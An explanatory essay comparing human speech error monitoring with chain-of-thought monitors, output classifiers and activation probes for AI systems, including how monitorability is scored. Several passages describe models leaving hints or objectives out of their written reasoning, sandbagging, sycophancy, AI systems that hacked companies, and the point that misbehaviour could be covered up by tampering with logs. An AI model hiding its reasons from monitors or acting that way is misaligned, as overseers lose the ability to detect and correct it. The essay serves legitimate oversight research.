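# Lessons from Human Speech Self-Monitoring for AI Systems That Generate First and Check Afterwards

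## How people produce speech and how AI outputs are checked

Speech self-monitoring is how speakers check their own speech for errors, both before and after they say the words. For example, a speaker might start to say "vertical", stop at the first sound and say "horizontal" instead. Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have collected slips and repairs like this for more than a century.

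Many safeguards on AI systems resemble the way people monitor their own speech. A language model (a program that writes text piece by piece, based on the text so far) produces some reasoning, an answer or a computer command, and a separate step accepts or rejects it. In both speech and AI, a *generator* produces the output and a *monitor* checks it for errors or harm. An AI system that works this way has a *generate-then-check design*. Little published work compares the two directly, so most lessons drawn from speech for AI are inferences rather than findings.

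### One sentence, from message to mouth

*Hierarchical Sequencing and Feedforward and Feedback Control Mechanisms in Speech Production* uses the example "the boy is chasing the dog". The speaker begins with a message that is not yet in words. It consists of the concepts of a boy, a dog and a chase, and a frame for who does what to whom. She then retrieves a *lemma* for each concept from her mental lexicon, the store of words she knows. A lemma is a word with its meaning and grammar but without its sound. She makes the boy the subject and the dog the object, turns "chase" into "is chasing", adds "the" twice and puts everything in order. *Inside the Syntactic Box* sets out Kathryn Bock and Willem Levelt's model, in which the speaker does all this grammatical work before retrieving any sounds.

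She then retrieves the sound form of each word and regroups the sounds into syllables, which often cross word boundaries. In "he passed us", for example, the last consonant of "passed" begins the syllable containing "us". She uses the syllables to build a phonetic plan, a set of instructions for the tongue, lips and voice. Her muscles then carry out the plan, which is called articulation. Going from concept to articulation takes about 600 milliseconds for a single word, according to an estimate by Peter Indefrey and Levelt reported in *Imperfect Language, Artificial Intelligence, and the Human Mind* (2025). In a whole sentence the stages overlap, and the speaker prepares later words while she says the first ones.

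Errors can enter at any stage. The *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database* defines a speech error as "an unintended, nonhabitual deviation from a speech plan", which excludes dialect, casual pronunciation and changes of mind. If a speaker means to say "the boy is chasing the dog" but says "the boy is chasing the cat", she has made a word error, because she picked the wrong lemma but pronounced it correctly. If she says "the doy is chasing the dog", she has made a sound error, because she chose the right words but produced the "d" of "dog" too early. The database's companion volume, *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database (SFUSED) Cantonese*, has a similar case in "leading list" for "reading list", where the "l" of "list" was active too soon and displaced the "r".

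A speaker repairing the word error would say "the boy is chasing the c- dog". Some repairs come very fast. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (Gauvin and Hartsuiker, 2020) takes the example "v- horizontal" from Levelt, in which the speaker cut off the wrong word so early that she can hardly have waited to hear it. Such cases are one reason psycholinguists believe that speakers have an internal channel, which checks speech before articulation, as well as an external channel, which works by hearing. The best-known account is Levelt's perceptual loop theory, in which the same comprehension system serves both channels.

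### How often speakers slip and how often they fix it

Riès reports in *Monitoring and Control* that healthy adults make about one error per thousand words while choosing from a lexicon of 50,000 to 100,000 words. *Modeling Interactions between Speech Production and Perception* notes that slips are rare enough that experimenters usually have to provoke them. Yet Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that speakers revise roughly one utterance in ten.

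Speakers often revise utterances that contain no slip, as when someone says "a glass" and then, to be clearer, "a tall glass", so the one-in-ten figure is not an error rate. If an utterance runs to ten words, one slip per thousand words means a slip in one utterance out of a hundred, and speakers revise ten times that many. Some of the gap may also arise because different studies count different things.

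The classic evidence on how often speakers correct their slips comes from Rudolf Meringer, an Austrian linguist who wrote down the slips he heard around 1900. Sieb Nooteboom reanalysed Meringer's collections and found that speakers had corrected 70–80% of the sound errors and 50–63% of the word errors. The true rates may be lower, because a collector has to notice a slip to write it down, and corrected slips are easier to notice. The collections also omit slips that speakers edit away silently. Some speakers surely notice a slip and let it pass, so the figures measure correction and only indirectly measure detection.

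### A reasoning model and the checks around it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought* (CoT), before it gives an answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In its chain of thought, it writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that the longest side is missing, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13. It then answers "30 cm". Each line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the 13 is available when it adds the sides. To produce each new piece of text, the model computes long lists of numbers called *activations*.

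Suppose a user asks a model for an email from a company's IT desk telling staff to confirm their passwords on a linked page. The model's chain of thought includes the points that this could be a security exercise or an attempt to steal passwords, that the user has not said which, and that a realistic tone will get more clicks. The model then writes the email. A developer can check this exchange in three places.

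A *CoT monitor* is a second model that reads the chain of thought, usually together with the request and the reply or actions, and returns a score for how suspicious they look. Here it would have the line about clicks as evidence. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment. It uses the term *monitorability* for how easy or hard a system is to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the method promising but possibly fragile, and imperfect because some misbehaviour gets past it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitoring the chain of thought works better than monitoring actions alone in practical settings.

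An *output classifier* runs later. It scores the email itself, often sentence by sentence as the text streams out, and can cut the reply off partway. Its input is only a polite message with a link in it, without the line about clicks.

An *activation probe* ignores the text and reads the numbers underneath. In the simplest version it computes a weighted sum,

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where h₁ to hₙ are the activations at some point in the model, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on examples with known labels, such as fraudulent and honest requests. If s passes a set level, the probe raises a flag. It can do so while the model is still processing the request, before a word of the reply exists. A high score means that the activations resemble those from earlier bad cases, which is evidence of a correlation and not an explanation of why the model wrote what it wrote.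 Developers tend to use several of these methods together, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote in May 2026 that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, while listing more than twenty ways in which they could degrade.

Two numbers describe how well such a monitor works. The *hit rate* is the share of real errors, or harmful outputs, that it flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. When errors are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than hits. Suppose a model writes 10,000 replies and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that flags 80 of the harmful replies and 99 of the 9,900 sound ones has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, but 99 of its 179 flags, more than half, are false alarms.

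Meringer's percentages are the closest thing to a hit rate for natural speech, but they come without a false-alarm rate. A collection of slips contains only errors, so it cannot show how often speakers break off over a word that was correct. The finding that speakers correct 70–80% of sound errors is therefore not fully comparable to an AI monitor's hit rate, which can be reported with a false-alarm rate.

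### Where the two sides line up

The table sets the stages of speech beside the parts of an AI system that most resemble them.

| In speech | Nearest AI counterpart | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention: the message, before any words | The request, and whatever the activations encode about how to meet it | Loose. The request comes from someone else, and the model has no separate stage for forming a message. |
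| Plan: the words, their order and their sounds | Activations while the model writes | Loose. Psycholinguists can name the stages of speech planning; a model's computation runs along many routes at once. |
| Inner speech: the words, planned but unspoken | Chain of thought | Loose, and the easiest to mistake for a close match. |
| Articulation | Writing the reply or carrying out the action | Fairly close, except that a system can hold finished text back, while a spoken sound is out at once. |
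| Listener | The user, or the software that receives a command | Fairly close, except that an output classifier can stand between model and user, where a speaker has nobody. |

The third row needs the most care, partly because "inner speech" has two meanings. In psycholinguistics, it is speech that someone has planned or silently produced but not articulated, such as the words "the boy is chasing the dog" in our example, just before the speaker says them. Philosophers and developmental psychologists use the term more broadly, for the voice in the head that people use to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) lists three views of how that voice relates to thought: it expresses thoughts, it helps people think, or it sometimes is a thought. In an argument by Wade Munroe that the entry describes, someone doing mental arithmetic silently repeats "six" to have the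 number ready for a later step.

Munroe's case looks a lot like the 13 in the triangle problem. A chain of thought is written text that feeds into the answer, and its words are mostly not the words of the answer. It is much more like thinking aloud than like a sentence prepared but not yet spoken. The philosopher David Chalmers also compares it to thinking aloud in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), because spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. Training encourages chains of thought to play this role. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought that most help the model reach an answer that earns a high reward.

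If a speaker's inner speech contains "cat" where "dog" should be, she will say "cat" unless she intervenes. An error in a model's chain of thought, however, may not affect its answer. Barez and colleagues describe a chain of thought that gives a triangle's longest side as 16, later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, and reaches the right answer. A monitor that flagged the 16 would have found a real mistake that had no effect on the result. A chain of thought can also omit something that did affect the answer. In experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, the researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

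Researchers often forget this distinction. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text shows what the model really computed. Among medical AI papers, 14 of 35 did. The assumption is clearly common, even though the language model's labels are rough. When the team sorted 100 papers by hand, their labels were within one level of the model's 80% of the time.

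### Earlier borrowings, and what they can support

The most direct use of human error monitoring in this literature is also in Barez and colleagues' 2025 paper. It describes the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that produces signals when people make mistakes or face conflicting responses, and proposes something comparable for models. The model would give each step of its chain of thought a confidence score or a consistency check, in effect testing whether the step follows from earlier ones, and would stop or revise where the score was low. The paper acknowledges that this internal critic might be as fallible as the model it checks, or so strict that it flags valid leaps. The critic would also miss cases where the model reaches an answer first and then produces reasoning to match, because each step can follow from the last even when the whole is a rationalisation. For those cases,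 the paper suggests altering the chain of thought to see whether the answer changes.

In the 2026 version, the comparison with human error monitoring now appears only in an appendix, next to a warning against anthropomorphising AI models. That seems the right place for it, since the mechanism was proposed without being tested.

Other papers mostly treat inner speech as an aid to thinking. *MIRROR* (2025) describes an AI architecture with an Inner Monologue Manager and a running first-person narrative, and predicts that the first-person framing will make the system more coherent. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) comes closer to monitoring. It says that inner speech helps people keep track of their own reasoning, and that complex reasoning overloads it. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) discusses comparator accounts of speech, in which the brain predicts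 how an utterance will sound and treats a mismatch as a sign of error.

*Private speech* (Liang, Tay and Dennis, 2026) compares a model's self-talk with the talk that young children direct at themselves while they play or work, such as "That looks crooked, I need to fix it". The researchers told GPT-4o, a model without a trained reasoning stage, that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with building blocks, and sorted what it wrote into ten categories from child psychology. The mix of categories correlated at 0.93 with one study of children and at 0.01 with another. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks, which were free play in one study and a goal-directed exercise in the other. Even the higher correlation shows only that the model's self-talk covered similar topics in similar proportions, not whether it caught any mistakes.

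Barez and colleagues give two reasons to expect monitoring to differ between models and people. First, training can lead a model, by design or by accident, to keep an objective in its activations and out of its text, whereas people are not normally trained to separate their thoughts from their words. This makes a monitor's job harder than catching the speech errors Meringer recorded. Second, researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that law and morality forbid with a person's thoughts, which gives a monitor evidence that no listener has.

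Findings about human speech can suggest failures to test for in AI systems. Meringer's speakers corrected sound errors more often than word errors. A sound error often produces a non-word like "doy", while a word error produces a real word in the wrong place. Chain-of-thought monitors might have the same weakness, catching garbled steps more readily than fluent steps with wrong content. A researcher could test this by planting both kinds of error in chains of thought, matching them for how much they change the answer, and comparing the monitors' hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. Meringer's percentages don't show what this test would find, and even if the monitors had the same gap, it could have a different cause.

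## What a monitor can see before and after the output

Comparing hit rates in that way assumes that the monitor has access to the error. Any check, in speech or in AI, can miss an error because the information it receives doesn't contain the error.

### Slips that nobody else can hear

People notice slips in their inner speech. Dell and Repka (1992) asked people to recite tongue twisters silently and report their mistakes. Oppenheim and Dell (2008) write in *Inner speech slips exhibit lexical bias, but not the phonemic similarity effect* that the slips people report in such experiments are often identical to the ones they make aloud. Gauvin and Hartsuiker invite sceptical readers to repeat "a quick witted cricket critic" in their heads three times, as fast as they can.

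Silent recitation shows that people can detect some errors without sound, but we can't use it to measure what fraction they detect. Only the speaker has access to the recitation, so nobody can count the slips she misses.

Experimenters can avoid this problem by having a speaker talk aloud while loud noise drowns out her voice, then using a clean recording to count the errors she fails to report. Lackner and Tuller used this method in 1979 and separated two kinds of sound error. Saying "d" for "b" is an error of place of articulation, because the speaker closes her mouth with her tongue instead of her lips. Saying "p" for "b" is a voicing error, because her lips move as they would for "b" and only the vibration of her vocal folds differs. Speakers caught 92% of place errors when they could hear themselves and 84% under noise. For voicing errors, the figures were 72% and 19%.

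The difference between 84% and 19% suggests that speakers relied partly on touch, since a speaker can easily feel whether her lips or her tongue made the closure, but voicing is much harder to feel. Gauvin and Hartsuiker list the sense of movement, and sound conducted through the bones of the skull, as sources of feedback that noise may not block. The 84% therefore probably overstates what the internal channel can do. Under noise, speakers caught fewer than one in five voicing errors, even with their speech plan and all other remaining feedback available.

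Postma and Noordanus (1996) compared four conditions: silent speech, mouthed speech (moving the lips without using the voice), speech under noise and normal speech. Speakers reported about the same number of errors in the first three and more in normal speech, so hearing evidently helps them detect errors. The result fits less well with the idea that speakers under noise detect many of their errors by touch, since they should then have reported more errors in mouthed speech than in silent speech. But the totals combine errors that speakers can feel with errors they can't, and the number of reports also depends on how many errors people made in each condition.

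In other experiments, noise did little to impair error detection. Nooteboom and Quené provoked slips such as "bood geer" for "good beer", and speakers who could not hear themselves still caught just as many errors well after starting the word. In *Verbal monitoring in Parkinson's disease*, healthy volunteers broke off within the first syllable of an error 40 times in normal conditions and 47 times under noise. The counts are small, but they are consistent with the earliest interruptions coming from the internal channel, as Levelt's "v- horizontal" example also suggests.

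These experiments are good evidence that speakers check what they plan to say before they say it. The evidence for any particular detection rate is weaker, because the share of errors that speakers catch without hearing themselves depends heavily on the kind of error.

### How much detail inner speech carries

A monitor that checks a plan can't find an error in a detail that the plan leaves out. Oppenheim and Dell tested how much detail inner speech contains by studying the slips people make in it. Forty-eight people recited four-word sequences, either aloud or silently, and stopped to report each error. In "lean reed reef leech", the likely slip is "leaf" for "reef", which is a real word and starts with a similar sound. In "bean reed reef beech", the likely slip is "beef", also a real word, but "b" is less similar to "r". With "wreath" in place of "reef", the slip becomes a non-word such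 as "leath".

Slips in ordinary speech favour real words over non-words, a tendency called lexical bias. They also favour swaps between similar sounds, which is called the phonemic similarity effect. Lexical bias suggests that whole words are active while the speaker plans. The similarity effect suggests that the *features* that make up each sound, such as its voicing and place of articulation, are active too. If inner speech lacked features, its slips should still favour real words but not swaps between similar sounds.

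Oppenheim and Dell found that people speaking aloud made 48 slips that formed words and 21 that formed non-words, compared with 36 and 20 when speaking silently. Aloud, people swapped similar sounds 66 times and dissimilar ones 36 times. This preference vanished in silent speech, with 39 similar swaps and 52 dissimilar ones. The researchers concluded that inner speech contains words and their sounds but only weak information about the features of those sounds. They added the important caveat that the inner speech that precedes talking aloud may be fuller, because the speaker is about to articulate it.

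Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011), in *Error biases in inner and overt speech*, suspected that people might not notice single-feature slips they can't hear. They ran three experiments with 112 speakers. Two included a noise condition, and one used tongue twisters from Oppenheim and Dell's later work. Noise did not change the pattern of slips that people reported. More surprisingly, the similarity effect appeared in silent speech in all three experiments.

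| Reported swaps, similar / dissimilar sounds | Aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Oppenheim and Dell | 66 / 36 | 39 / 52 |
| Corley and colleagues, experiment 1 | 34 / 12 | 28 / 16 |
| Corley and colleagues, experiment 2 | 53 / 21 | 50 / 29 |
| Corley and colleagues, experiment 3 | 43 / 14 | 27 / 13 |

Corley and colleagues concluded that plans for inner speech include features even when the speaker doesn't intend to talk. Oppenheim (2012), in *The Case for Subphonemic Attenuation in Inner Speech*, replied that finding an effect in both kinds of speech doesn't show that it is equally strong in both. The table supports his objection. Across the three Edinburgh experiments, similar swaps outnumbered dissimilar ones by 130 to 47 aloud (a ratio of 2.8) and by 105 to 58 in silence (1.8). Corley and colleagues had tested for this difference, found p = 0.09, and treated the effects as equal. When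 Oppenheim pooled their data with his own, giving roughly 900 slips, the similarity effect was about 1.6 times as large in speech aloud as in inner speech (p = 0.0006).

Corley and colleagues were right that silent speech can contain features, as Oppenheim accepts, but Oppenheim has the stronger case about how much. The amount seems to vary with what the speaker is doing. In an experiment that Oppenheim and Dell published in 2010, silently mouthing the words restored a similarity effect like that of speech aloud, although the speakers still heard nothing. This would fit the account in *The ConDialInt Model*, in which inner speech uses the machinery of ordinary speech but can break off at different stages. *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*, a later review by Dell and Oppenheim (2012), also concluded that inner speech has reduced articulatory detail, and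 *Inner versus Overt Speech Production* describes some support from recordings of brain activity in adults.

All of these slip counts depend on what people noticed. In the Edinburgh experiments, a listener also counted errors in recordings of the overt speech. For the main type of slip, in which the third word took the wrong first sound, speakers reported 142 and the listener found 270, about twice as many. This is only a rough guide to the hit rate, because some of the recitations took place under noise and nobody matched the two lists slip by slip. For silent speech, there is no listener's count to compare with the speakers' reports.

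It is also uncertain how well silent recitation represents the internal channel people use while talking. Hearing words normally triggers eye movements. Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that several experiments used these movements to look for effects of perceiving inner speech while people spoke aloud, and found no such effects. Speakers may check their plans without doing anything like listening to them. If so, the limited detail of silent speech would be weak evidence about what an internal monitor can use.

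### The two channels in a brain scanner

Brain imaging can also be used to compare internal with external monitoring. In *Cortico-Cerebellar Monitoring of Speech Sequence Production*, Todorović, Anton and colleagues (2024) scanned 24 French speakers as they pronounced meaningless syllables, using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. Half of the syllables used consonant combinations common in French, and the other half used combinations that French doesn't allow, which speakers were more likely to get wrong.

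To isolate internal monitoring, the researchers compared difficult syllables with easy ones, using only syllables that people pronounced correctly. They reasoned that a speaker who gets a difficult syllable right must have checked her plan more closely. To isolate external monitoring, they compared spoken errors with correct syllables. Crus I, a part of the cerebellum, was active in both comparisons, and so was the pre-supplementary motor area, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning movements. The anterior cingulate cortex was active only when people made errors aloud.

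This pattern suggests that the channels share some machinery and that spoken errors engage additional machinery. The evidence for the internal channel is less direct. Unfamiliar clusters are harder to plan and pronounce as well as more likely to produce errors, so the extra activity could come from effort or learning rather than monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that each comparison mixes both kinds of monitoring, in different proportions. The scans also show where activity rises but not what information is available to the monitor there, and the voicing errors are still more useful evidence on that question.

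### What the chain of thought adds

An AI monitor can learn more from the reasoning a model writes before its output than from the output itself, partly because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, the reward depends mostly on the final answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that the reasoning may therefore contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intent to misbehave.

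Rein (2026) writes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that when AI systems recently did things like hack other companies, they left a great deal of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, which made the misbehaviour much easier to notice. He warns that such records help only as long as the AI system can't tamper with them.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues built 13 evaluations to measure what the reasoning adds. The evaluations fall into three types and cover 24 test environments.

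- An **intervention** evaluation changes something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and tests whether the monitor can find out why the model's behaviour changed.
- A **process** evaluation uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
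- An **outcome-property** evaluation concerns something that researchers can verify in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The researchers also varied what the monitor could read: the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and final answer. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped, especially when it could read the chain of thought.

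OpenAI reports that a small model at high reasoning effort can come close to the capability of a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor. This takes more computing power and sometimes loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI plausibly suggests that larger models might be harder to monitor because they do more computation for each piece of text they write, so more of their reasoning can stay in the activations. However, the researchers trained each model in this comparison only once, and one model was well off the trend.

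These results describe models from 2025. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that several of the properties they depend on are weakening.

### How to score a monitor when the cause is hidden

The metric in *Monitoring Monitorability* is called g-mean². In its simplest form, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets it out, it is the product of the monitor's sensitivity and its specificity. In the terms used earlier,

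g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor that flags everything has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1, so it scores 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that flags replies by coin toss scores 0.25. The monitor from the earlier example scores 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79, even though more than half of its flags were false alarms. The metric doesn't account for how rare harmful replies are, so a developer can't tell from a high score how many of the flags will be worth a person's time.

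In an intervention evaluation, a single run can't show whether a hint changed the model's answer. If the hint points to answer B and the model answers B, it might have done so anyway. The researchers therefore run the same problem many times with the hint and many times without it, and compare how often the model answers B.

Suppose the model answers B in 20 runs out of 100 without the hint and in 80 out of 100 with it. The *total effect* of the hint is

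TE = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

Dividing this by the rate with the hint gives the smallest share of the B answers that the hint must have caused:

R = TE / 0.80 = 0.75.

So the hint accounts for at least 60 of the 80 B answers. Now suppose the monitor attributes 40 of the 80 to the hint, a flag rate of 0.5. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for its sensitivity:

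sensitivity = min(flag rate / R, 1) = 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

The full score multiplies this by the geometric mean of two specificities, one for runs without the hint and one for runs with it. If the monitor flags none of the 100 runs without the hint and wrongly flags 4 of the 20 hinted runs where the model did not answer B, the specificities are 1 and 0.8. Their geometric mean is √(1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.89, and the full score is about 0.60.

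The formula can overstate a monitor's sensitivity because it counts flags without checking whether the hint caused the flagged answers. A monitor that flags 60 of the 80 B answers at random would have a flag rate equal to R, and therefore a perfect sensitivity of 1. But if the hint caused exactly 60 of those answers, on average only 45 of the flags would fall on them, and the monitor would miss the other 15. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that the score uses observed outcomes, while the real target is what would have happened without the hint. It also notes that an outcome-based definition leaves out cases where the hint changes the model's reasoning but not its answer.

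Chance can also distort a monitor's score. If a hint has no effect on a problem, random variation will still make the effect look positive about half the time, and the monitor then gets a poor score for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. In the original paper, monitorability seemed to drop late in training on one evaluation of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In a follow-up post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the drop to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging, and the metric was scoring ordinary wrong answers.

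To fix this, the researchers split the 30 runs in each condition. They use 18 to decide whether the hint has a clear effect, meaning one larger than 1.96 times its standard error, and score the monitor on the other 12. This prevents the same lucky runs from both qualifying a problem and inflating its result. With this filter, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 of training onwards, and the researchers consider those later scores too unreliable to report.

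The correction makes the scores more trustworthy, but it leaves open what they show about safety. The filter keeps only the problems on which a hint worked for a given model, so two models' scores can be based on different problems. A more basic objection is that a monitor can spot a professor's hint in the reasoning, or identify a theorem in a proof, without catching a model in a harmful act. The outcome-property evaluations come closer, but they require researchers to know for certain whether the model misbehaved, which is often hard to establish in realistic tasks.

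OpenAI concedes part of this, warning that its tests may be unrealistic, that models may recognise them as tests, and that researchers will have fewer misdeeds to detect as models behave better. We can reasonably conclude that the chain of thought is better evidence than the output alone on these tests, but we can't infer from the scores how often a monitor would catch a serious, unprompted misdeed.

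### What never gets written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes two reasons why a model's thinking might appear in its text. On a hard enough task, the model has to write down intermediate results, because it can do only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text and uses the text as working memory. On easier tasks, it may write out its thinking only from habit. A monitor can rely on the text much more in the hard cases, because a model that stops writing down steps it needs will start to fail, while one that drops a habit can perform just as well.

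The hint experiments by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to be among the easier cases, because adopting an answer that someone else has suggested takes hardly any working memory, and the model can do it without writing about it. A monitor that relied on explicit mentions would miss about three-quarters of the cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint. But this doesn't mean that a model could hide three-quarters of a complicated scheme, since a long plan would require the activations to hold far more information.

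OpenAI's own evaluations show a similar weakness. Its models were mostly quite monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, an evaluation that tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. A model can agree with a user, or take a hint, without writing out any reasoning. That may be why the monitor found so little, though OpenAI doesn't establish the cause.

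Some omissions are harmless. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing long multiplication uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it in its chain of thought, but a monitor that can do basic arithmetic can fill in the step. This is why they distinguish monitorability from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the text describes the model's actual computation. A missing step matters when the monitor can't reconstruct it, and an unstated reason for preferring an answer is much harder to reconstruct than a simple multiplication. Fuller text doesn't always help either. In the Science News report *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) writes that innocent-looking reasoning can mislead a monitor when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

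Based on the speech experiments, we would expect an inner channel to reveal errors that the output doesn't, and also to have gaps of its own. The AI evidence supports both predictions, but the gaps are in different places. Silent speech keeps the words but loses some of the detail that comes later, close to articulation, whereas a chain of thought can omit the earlier influence that led the model to its answer. Findings about features in inner speech therefore can't be used to estimate how many influences a chain of thought omits.

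A speaker who listens to herself can catch voicing details that she missed when checking before she spoke, but an output classifier can't recover a reason that the model leaves out. If a model picks B because of a hint and never mentions the hint, its answer looks the same as an honest one. Output checks work better when the action itself is harmful. A command that deletes a company's files appears in the logs, whatever the model wrote beforehand. To detect a hidden reason, a monitor needs either more text from the model or evidence from before the output, which activation probes try to supply.

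To give the monitor more text to read, OpenAI researchers asked a model follow-up questions after it had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and showed the monitor both the original and the new chain of thought. This improved monitorability, most of all when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time, and asking repeatedly improved it further. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and call the results preliminary. The improvement was smaller when the monitor read only the model's reply to the follow-up question, without the reasoning behind it, so even under direct questioning the models put things in their reasoning that they left out of their answers.

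## What tells a monitor that something is wrong

A monitor needs a way to tell errors from correct output. Without one, it can miss an error even when it receives all the relevant evidence. If a speaker says "chair" when she meant "table", nothing in the sound of the word shows the mistake. Psycholinguists disagree about how she notices it. She may compare the word with what she meant, compare the sensations of speaking with the ones she expected, or detect that two words were competing closely when she chose one.

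### Comparing the word with the intention

In Levelt's perceptual loop theory, a speaker understands her own speech the same way she understands other people's. Suppose she wants to refer to a table and says "chair". She recognises the word from either its planned form or its sound, retrieves its meaning, and compares that meaning with the one she intended. Levelt (1992), in *The Perceptual Loop Theory Not Disconfirmed*, describes the result as a mismatch at the conceptual level, which she may become aware of.

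The psychologist Donald MacKay objected that perception starts from sounds, and that the sounds of a wrongly chosen word are all correct. Levelt replied that other listeners start from sounds too, yet if he points at a chair and says "table", his hearer will probably notice.

Levelt's theory requires little extra mechanism, since people already have to get from sounds to meanings whenever they listen. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, defends a rival account but acknowledges that Levelt's is unusually broad. A speaker who listens to herself could notice vagueness, incoherence or a remark that her audience won't follow, as well as wrong words. However, Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that the theory doesn't specify which form of the intended speech the speaker compares with which form of the perceived speech. Levelt himself wrote in 1992 that the theory was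 hard to disconfirm.

In *Halting in Single Word Production*, Slevc and Ferreira tested whether speakers catch wrong words by comparing meanings or sounds. People named pictures, but had to stop if they heard or saw a word other than the picture's name. If speakers check their plans through the comprehension system, that word should act much like a wrong word in the plan, and it should be harder to catch the more it resembles the right one. A speaker about to say "cat" should have trouble stopping for "dog" if she compares meanings, and for "cap" if she compares sounds.

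Similarity of sound made it harder for people to stop, but similarity of meaning did not. *Modeling Interactions between Speech Production and Perception* reports that people stopped on about 20% of trials when the signal sounded like the picture's name, and on about 40% when it was similar in meaning or unrelated. In the last of the five experiments in the journal version of *Halting in single word production*, the emotional tone of the word also affected stopping, but similarity of meaning again had no effect.

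This fits poorly with a theory in which speakers mainly compare meanings, but better with one in which they also compare sounds. Stopping at someone else's word also differs from catching one's own mistake. A word that sounds like the picture's name may help the speaker retrieve the sounds she is trying to withhold, which would make stopping harder regardless of how she normally checks her plans.

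In another experiment, Lind and colleagues had people name the colour of printed words (a Stroop task) and sometimes replaced the word they heard themselves say through headphones. Someone who said "green" might hear "grey". People sometimes accepted the substitute as their own word, although it differed from the word they intended in both meaning and sound. Gauvin and Hartsuiker note that people detected roughly 73% of the swaps, and that the demands of the task may explain some of the misses. Even so, the accepted swaps suggest that speakers sometimes lack a firm record of the intended word to check the sound against.

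### Predicting how speech will sound and feel

A *forward model* predicts the sensory results of a movement. The most detailed one for speech is DIVA, developed by the neuroscientist Frank Guenther. When a speaker starts a syllable, she activates a stored motor programme and two targets, one for how the syllable should sound and one for how it should feel in her mouth. She then compares these targets with what she hears and feels.

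Suppose the target for a vowel includes a frequency of 600 hertz and she hears 660. The error is 60 hertz, but a difference in hertz isn't an instruction to the tongue, so DIVA includes an *inverse model* that converts the difference in sound into a change in movement. A gain factor sets how much of the error to correct at once. With a gain of 0.5, she would correct half of it. The full command to her vocal tract is a sum:

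movement = stored command + correction from hearing + correction from touch.

The corrections also update the stored programme, so the next attempt starts closer to the target. DIVA explains well how people adjust their voices when an experimenter alters what they hear, and how children learn the sounds of a language. But DIVA works only once some movement has begun so, as Nozari notes, it can't explain how a speaker detects an error before she moves.

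Gregory Hickok's hierarchical model, which builds on DIVA, adds an internal loop to deal with such cases. When the speaker selects the word "cat", she activates both its expected sounds and a motor programme. The expected sounds strengthen the matching programme, which in turn suppresses them. If she has activated the programme for "cap" by mistake, nothing suppresses the expected sounds of "cat", and their continued activity is the error signal.

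Recordings of brain activity fit part of this account. The auditory cortex responds less to a person's voice while she is speaking than when she listens to a recording of it. It also responds about 170 milliseconds after people imagine articulating a syllable. However, Gauvin and Hartsuiker point out that this second response is an increase, whereas Hickok's model includes suppression. They also doubt that anyone can imagine saying "ba" without imagining its sound, so the response may come from the imagined sound rather than from a prediction. Nozari and Novick's review, *Monitoring and control in language production*, found no evidence so far that damage to these perceptual representations impairs error detection.

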